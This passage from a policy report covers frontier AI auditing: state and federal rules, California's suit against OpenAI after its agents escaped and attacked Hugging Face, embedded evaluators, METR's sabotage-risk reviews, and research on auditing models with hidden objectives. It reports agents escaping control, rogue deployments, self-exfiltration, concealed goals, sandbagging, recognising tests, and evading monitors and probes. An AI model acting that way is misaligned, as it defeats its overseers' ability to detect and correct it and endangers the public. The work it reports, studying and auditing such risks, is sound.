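The third promise is almost impossible to break, because a company could call nearly any monitoring "appropriate". An auditor could object that the framework doesn't describe how the company manages the risk, as the Act requires. That objection seems right, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be, and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract may not insist on more.

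The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, even if the auditor finds no deviation. For example, the auditor could write that the company monitors 40% of its agents' sessions, and readers could decide whether that was appropriate. However, the company may redact the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as long as it describes and justifies each redaction. The state also gets a redacted copy, and the company only has to keep the full report, so the attorney general might need an investigation or a lawsuit to read it.

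Companies can also change their frameworks between audits. Suppose a model raises novices' success by 25 points in April. On 1 May the company raises its limit from 20 to 30 points, and on 10 May it releases the model without stronger safeguards. The Act gives the company 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so the new limit might still be unpublished on the day of the release. A careful auditor would judge the release by the version in force on 10 May, but the Act doesn't specify whether a version can be in force before the company publishes it. If it can't, and the new limit was still unpublished, the 20-point limit applied and the company broke its promise.

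Zhu found that developers often weakened commitments silently, and the duty to justify changes should make that riskier. But the justification doesn't have to be convincing, and the Act doesn't require a list of changes, so a single general explanation might be enough for a revision with dozens of material changes.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

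1. The company has internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
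4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from both and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

One control might be an alarm that sounds when an agent leaves its test environment. The internal team would check that the alarm works, the outside auditor could test it independently by staging an escape, and the board committee would make sure the company repaired the alarm if it was broken.

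The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It also sets no audit criteria or standards for auditors' qualifications and independence, and it doesn't require their findings to be published. One company could have an outsider spend a year with its engineers, another could commission a two-week test of its alarms, and both could say they had completed the third layer.

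The accord may still have some effect. When OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators in November, it said this work supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord also suggests that turning the four steps into law may eventually make sense.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill that would require outside audits, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) of July 2026, was already before Congress. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would set uniform national rules on independent audits, transparency, incident reports and catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Only the largest developers, those above high thresholds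 for revenue and spending on computing power, would have to let independent verification organizations check their work, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), which relays reporting by POLITICO.

The bill had not become law in September, when Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, told a sponsor that the company could support the verification provision. Diario Libre describes OpenAI's support as focused on this provision, so it was not an endorsement of the whole bill. It also gives little indication of which audits OpenAI would accept, because that depends heavily on the criteria and who writes them.

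Under the Illinois law, a developer could comply with a federal law instead of parts of the state's, but only if the state designates the federal law as equivalent. The federal law would have to require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones or stricter.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that this law prohibits "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. The reported grounds do not include SB 53.

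One possible reason is that the frontier laws mainly address catastrophes. The Illinois law, whose definitions closely follow SB 53's, counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Most of its reportable incidents involve a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company's servers might not be reportable.

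The suit is partly about whether OpenAI's safety statements were true. Bonta's office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. To decide whether those assurances were deceptive, a court would have to compare them with what happened inside the company. An auditor makes a similar comparison, but a court can compel evidence and hear witnesses under oath. The nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public, so a company could lose on it even if it had promised nothing.

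No court has tested the allegations, and none may ever rule on the assurances, since the two sides could settle. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

Before suing, Bonta's office had also tried to get the evidence by subpoena. It served one in September, but according to the complaint, OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, even a state's chief legal officer could not readily obtain the kind of records that an Illinois auditor will be entitled to see.

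The suit seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would add up to only $200,000, though a court might count very differently. The other remedies could matter much more to OpenAI, because Bonta wants the court to order better monitoring and secure test environments, and to make the company give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

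### A company's own rules or common requirements

The best argument for auditing companies against their own rules is that nobody yet knows what the common rules should be. The National Law Review points out that detailed technical requirements could quickly become obsolete, and that developers have knowledge which regulators lack. Tests of AI systems are also unreliable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says that they become less accurate as the systems become more complex. A law requiring today's tests might force companies to keep running them after better ones existed. A law that instead holds each company to its own framework can enforce promises that go further than any legislature would demand.

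This approach also penalises precision. A company that promises to monitor every agent session and monitors 99% of them has broken its framework, while one that promises "appropriate" monitoring and monitors 40% probably hasn't. After a few audits, a cautious lawyer would advise the first company to make its commitments vaguer. The two companies' audit reports would also be hard to compare, because "substantially complied" would mean something different in each.

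Common requirements would avoid both problems and help outsiders who have little power to negotiate. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days to evaluate its Astra model, but SecureBio got only four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

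The case for common requirements is stronger for procedures and reporting than for risk thresholds. A legislature can give evaluators 20 days, or stop a company from using a new threshold before publishing it, without knowing which biological test is best. Choosing the threshold would be much harder. The legislature could still make every developer report the same few facts, such as the share of agent sessions it monitors and who can stop a release. A company with lenient rules would still pass its audit, but its customers could see how lenient the rules were.

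## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The compulsory audits in Illinois don't start until 2028, but some frontier developers already let outsiders examine their work by agreement. In October 2025, Anthropic's outside evaluators mostly read documents the company sent them. A year later, six outside evaluators had office space there. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems, records or staff. The developer still chooses its evaluators and negotiates what they may see, so the value of their findings depends heavily on the terms of each agreement.

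Many of these evaluators come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies for years. Donors fund METR, and it accepts no payment for this work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, the companies give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

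### Anthropic's first sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. By sabotage risk it meant the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, mainly for three reasons:

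- Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

METR agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It had read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. It had also sent Anthropic a checklist of facts its conclusions would depend on, and followed up in writing and in calls with staff. It asked, among other things, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. METR published the checklist but not Anthropic's answers,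 and for many claims it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions. METR considered how much had been removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. Because METR had both the redacted and unredacted versions, it could confirm that Anthropic had marked every cut in place, so readers can trust that the unmarked passages are complete.

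METR found the redactions reasonable, but its conclusions relied on some of the hidden information. This included an estimate of the increase in effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4, compared with an earlier model. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information, and the public report now states that METR received the estimate. Readers therefore know that METR took the estimate into account, but can't judge it themselves.

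METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about Opus 4's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Anthropic treated this text as strong evidence that Opus 4 was not concealing bad goals. METR replied that a model might have such goals without writing them down, so Anthropic could be overconfident about what its monitoring would catch. METR still thought this unlikely for Opus 4, given experience with its predecessors and the model's limited abilities.

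METR's review of Anthropic's report changed as the two organisations exchanged drafts. An earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one lists 9 minor and 3 significant. Anthropic fixed many of the problems in its report, which is a good result for a review. But readers would need the earlier drafts to tell which of the missing issues Anthropic fixed and which METR dropped.

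### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

METR reviewed a second sabotage report in March 2026. This time Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and made five redactions. METR accepted all five, but thought Anthropic could safely have published some of the information in one of them. It also corrected Anthropic's stated reason for one redaction, which was labeled "public safety" but was partly about the company's own security.

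METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, though with more reservations. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR marked its agreement with this claim as "uncertain", because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, and because outside tests had found milder misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. METR also objected to the evidence that the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, which came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic employees.

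Anthropic's private answers changed some of METR's judgments. Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains a model, for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them and staff had done a basic check of those by hand. Together with other details, this persuaded METR to downgrade a significant issue to a minor one. Anthropic also admitted that an experiment on covert behaviour had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

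Both admissions suggest the questions were worth asking. But METR learned of the problems because Anthropic told it, and a less candid company could have left them out. METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An assessor who must reach a conclusion before release doesn't have that evidence.

Timing was also a problem, because METR (2026) reviewed a February version and a March version of the report and expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the later one, though not necessarily word for word. METR (2026) published another pair of reviews in May, on the risks of AI that automates research and development. Readers of such reviews have to check which version METR saw and whether the public text still matches it.

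### One report on four companies

METR next examined how companies use AI agents internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

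METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. Because the assessment covers companies rather than a single model, METR can repeat it periodically without waiting for a model release.

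The companies had no right to approve the publication, although some earlier agreements had given them one. They saw a draft a week in advance, and METR made minor corrections and additions based on their comments. But METR is frank about the concessions it made:

- A company could leave at any time before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part.
- A company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.
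- METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships with them.

Silent exit is probably the most damaging of these. If a fifth company had joined, seen an alarming private report and withdrawn, the public report would look the same. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. Any careful assessor might do that, but METR admits that relationships affected its judgment, which makes it harder to be sure it would always apply the same standard to a company it didn't need.

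Outside evaluators were meanwhile getting more hands-on access. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks testing a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This access meant METR could find weaknesses itself rather than rely on Anthropic's account of how well the systems worked.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated what had happened, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. At first they had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

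The researchers received far more material than three people could read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledge in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said that good methods for overseeing many AI agents working together did not yet exist.

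Mother Jones fairly calls this "not exactly a complete study", but the researchers disclosed the limits themselves. The case also shows that a company can comply with a request for records and still leave an assessor unable to use them properly. Three people on site for six days have at most 18 working days in total. An investigator who had already been there for months would at least have known which logs to open first.

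From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and their OpenAI devices never left the building.

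The researchers found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using. The two nonprofits have not verified the fixes, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's statement.

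### The pace of development at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published findings on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic had given it internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup.

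According to METR, Anthropic appeared to have doubled its average rate of progress on benchmarks, making as much progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR's researchers were not unanimous, and Scripps News reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely they could present their estimates.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. He wrote, "We redacted a lot," in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried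 about.

This is a better reason for secrecy than embarrassment, but it means readers can check only some of the findings. Anyone can plot the published scores of Anthropic's released models against their release dates and see whether progress has sped up. But a sceptic who thinks Anthropic simply bought more computing power can't test METR's explanation, because the evidence for it includes scores of unreleased models, internal estimates and confidential interviews. The sceptic has to trust METR's judgment or wait for another assessor to get similar access and reach the same conclusion.

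### From pledges to agreements

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, and said that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, had long wanted such an arrangement. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new programmes may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if developers ignore the findings in their decisions.

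OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before findings are published, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense when an assessor finds a security hole, but less sense when the assessor finds that someone skipped a required approval, because that can't be fixed afterward. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

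Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on these risks. The six are not allowed to share what they learn even with METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

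METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.

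OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert attempts to control them or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit, will review the quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models. Goodfire, a research lab that studies what happens inside AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

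The table compares the five arrangements. "Not stated" refers to the public descriptions, and the contracts may be more specific.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six | Six | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Duration | Not stated | Four months | Not stated | Six weeks from early December | Not stated |
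| Models and records | About the same as Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data or legally privileged information; model architecture only case by case | Selected models, including unreleased ones and saved versions from training; relevant code, data and monitoring records | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access", undefined |
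| Access to staff | Staff encouraged to share information | Staff OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Not stated | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Not stated |
| Internal messages | Not stated | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| Payment | None, under METR's general policy | Not stated | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Not stated |
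| Company attestation | Not stated | Needed to publish what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Not stated | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Not stated |
| Right to publish | No veto by Anthropic; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect them | Not stated | Own report, but no results on internal-only models | Plans to publish what it learns |

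Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the public will get results only for released models. This matters because an internal model may be more capable and have weaker safeguards. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce will also report what extra access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, so readers can see some of the gaps in its evidence.

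Goodfire's role differs from that of the other three. ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Its work may well make the models safer, but it looks more like technical help than independent assessment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi compares it to contract work.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the one at large banks, where regulators station examiners inside the building, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Unlike banks, which can't choose their regulators, Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators. Experts who spoke to Reuters saw this as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

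### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's terms give outside evaluators much less access than employees normally have. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate quoted by thezvi, considers METR's part extremely narrow, although he thinks the collaborations are a reasonable first step. thezvi points out that OpenAI linked the pilots to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

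In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Access to employees matters because they can tell an assessor what it has missed. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably deter an engineer who wanted to report a problem discreetly.

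Some of the strongest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers say the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and they see it as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

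One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised them employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. People who have lost their jobs may be harsher on their former employer than others would be, but Balesni's account is consistent with the published terms. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make the remaining staff more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

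OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

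The lack of standards is a weak defence for OpenAI, because Altman's promise set a fairly clear standard and Anthropic had come much closer to meeting it a month earlier. OpenAI's better argument is that evaluators who work with several developers, as METR does with both companies, might carry secrets between them. But Anthropic has the same problem, and dealt with it by isolating METR's embedded team and withholding a few kinds of information, while giving the team broad access to the rest.

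### Checking that a company follows its own procedures

An assessor could do everything in these four pilots well and still not learn whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. thezvi regards checking this as the main job of an embedded evaluator and finds that none of the pilots does it. Apollo itself says that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to a warning.

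Apollo would have no clear right to see the approval records if it tried to check the previous section's hypothetical promise that the chief safety officer approves any extensive internal use of a new model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. The four agreed claims cover how models behave and whether anyone could detect that behaviour, but not approvals.

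Now suppose approvals were within Apollo's scope, and an engineer on the approved list mentioned that her team had started using a model on Monday, three days before the officer signed. Apollo could not publish this on her word alone. It would need either an attestation, which is a formal statement from OpenAI that the fact is true, or independent evidence, such as an access log from Monday. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

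This rule gives OpenAI a say over findings that would embarrass it, though it has some justification, since an engineer can misremember a date and a company shouldn't have to answer for rumours. The remedy is access to records, because an assessor who can read the log doesn't need the attestation. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but it may still do so for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the stated reason was genuine.

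Under Anthropic's terms, METR would have a much better chance. Its team could look for the log in the systems that Anthropic's risk teams use and talk to the engineer without asking first. Anthropic can't veto findings about its practices, and it would find it hard to argue that a late signature was a trade secret. However, the public terms don't state whether METR can interview staff in private, which it had proposed the day before the announcement. They also don't commit METR to checking each promise in Anthropic's safety framework. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which would be a first-party assessment until somebody else checked it.

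The length of a visit also matters. Over several months, an assessor may see a company decide whether to release a model, when staff are under pressure to cut corners. In six weeks, it may see no release and would have to reconstruct earlier ones from records. An advantage of old records is that staff created them before they knew an outsider would read them.

OpenAI may move closer to this kind of check in 2027. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks, which would include information on how test results influence decisions to release a model. An assessor could then compare a bad result with what the company did next. The two organizations have not yet agreed on the details of the assessment.

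## AI Assurance Levels and the conditions of a reliable audit

Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI differ in what they can see and whom they may talk to, so two "independent assessments" can deserve very different amounts of trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to show these differences. A level describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

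The scale is based on the requirements that auditors have deep access to the company and be independent of it. Researchers have tested both, although the best test of independence took place at factories in India.

### The four levels

| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One AI system and the decisions about it | One or more systems, plus wider company practices | All the company's activities | The same, plus a search for active deception |
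| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | All models, training data and relevant internal messages; authority to examine any decision | Tamper-evident records; chips and data centres; inspections at short notice |
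| Taken on trust | Most of what the company says | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat |
| Example of a justified conclusion | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and this release followed the procedure | The company had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |
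| Rough cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on how to protect trade secrets. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but might become so in 2027 with early investment. They were very unsure of these dates and of the costs.

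Auditors at levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch fraud. Level 4 is for situations where each side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

Higher levels also protect against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. An auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled but never learn of an internal research model with far broader permissions. Or the company might protect its public service carefully but leave the model itself easy to steal, and a thief could then run it without the safeguards the auditor had praised.

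### "We follow our safety framework"

In the earlier example of an Illinois audit, the company's framework committed it to biology tests before every release, the chief safety officer's approval of extensive internal use, and "appropriate" monitoring of agents. Audits at the four levels would give very different support to the claim that the company follows this framework.

At level 1, the auditor reads the framework, interviews a few key staff and runs her own biology tests on one model. The company gives her a signed statement that it completed its tests before release. She could notice that a required document doesn't exist, but her conclusion would cover only this model and depend heavily on the signed statement.

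At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests to see whether she gets the same results, and checks that the model she tested is the one customers use. She also reads a sample of approval records and asks engineers in several departments what happens in practice. She could find an approval that the safety officer signed three days late, if it was in her sample. She still couldn't find a model that the company had left off its list.

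At level 3, she can look for such a model by checking how the company used its computing power. Suppose its chips did 100 units of work this year and the listed models account for 93. The company then has to explain the other 7, which might be routine maintenance or a model that nobody approved. She also watches major release decisions as the company makes them, rather than reconstructing them from minutes.

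All of this assumes that the records of computing power are genuine. At level 4, several teams with no connection to each other check those records against evidence from the hardware. They inspect data centres unannounced and offer bounties to employees who report hidden computing.

Even a level 4 audit could show little about whether a company kept the third promise, because the promise is vague. The levels measure confidence that a company meets a standard, not how demanding the standard is.

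METR's team at Anthropic already has much of the access that level 2 requires, but its presence doesn't amount to a level 2 audit of this claim without a commitment to check the whole framework.

### Whether deeper access finds more

Developers are reluctant to let outsiders examine the internals of their models, so it matters how much auditors gain from doing so. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its training scored its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams tried to identify the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

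Seth and Sankarapu (2026) report in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that teams with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal computations, did materially better than the team without access to the data, presumably the one that failed. The result supports deep access, but it comes from only four teams and doesn't show whether the tools or the data made the difference.

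Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, ran a much larger test with AI agents as the auditors. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. It made the model continue raw text instead of replying as an assistant, and used a second model to write many different openings. This tool doesn't need access to the model's internals, but a developer would still have to grant more access than a public chat window provides.

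Tools that examine the model's internals did worse. They raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on the models trained more strongly against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

The results also varied by behaviour. Some models secretly tried to make users emotionally attached to them, and the agent found this reliably through ordinary chat, which is encouraging for testing the invented assistant for lonely users from outside. Other models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when asked about a specific law. In one version of this test, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chat, in 8 with a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model, and in 15 with each of two tools that don't use the model's internals.

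This weakens the case for giving auditors access to a model's internals in every audit, but a more capable agent or a human expert might use the same tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an experiment in which auditors without internal access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Deep access also covers much more than the model. The late approval in the example above would be recorded in a company log, and no analysis of the model would reveal it.

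### Models that recognise a test

Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests can never settle some claims. These tests can reveal a dangerous capability or measure bias, but they can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hid its objective during every test would produce the same test results as one that never had it.

If a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in 1% of tests, the probability that it passes 500 independent tests is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A clean record would then be strong evidence that a model has no such objective. But if a model with a hidden objective recognises all 500 tests and behaves well in them, the probability that it passes is 100%, so a clean record provides no evidence that the objective is absent.

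Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that governance documents presume and the access that independent verifiers can get. They find it in most of the 21 documents they examine, though they checked only four against the primary text. They also somewhat overstate what governments demand. The Illinois auditor, for example, has to judge whether a developer kept its promises, but doesn't have to certify that the developer's models have no hidden objectives. The argument applies much better to developers' own claims about their models, including Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was unlikely to have persistent dangerous goals.

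Seth and Sankarapu want to supplement tests with evidence from inside the model, such as probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only 100 of a million responses were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them and also raise about 10,000 false alarms. A developer could also train a model to satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this risk and propose combining three kinds of internal evidence, because it would be harder to train a model to satisfy all three. They agree that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

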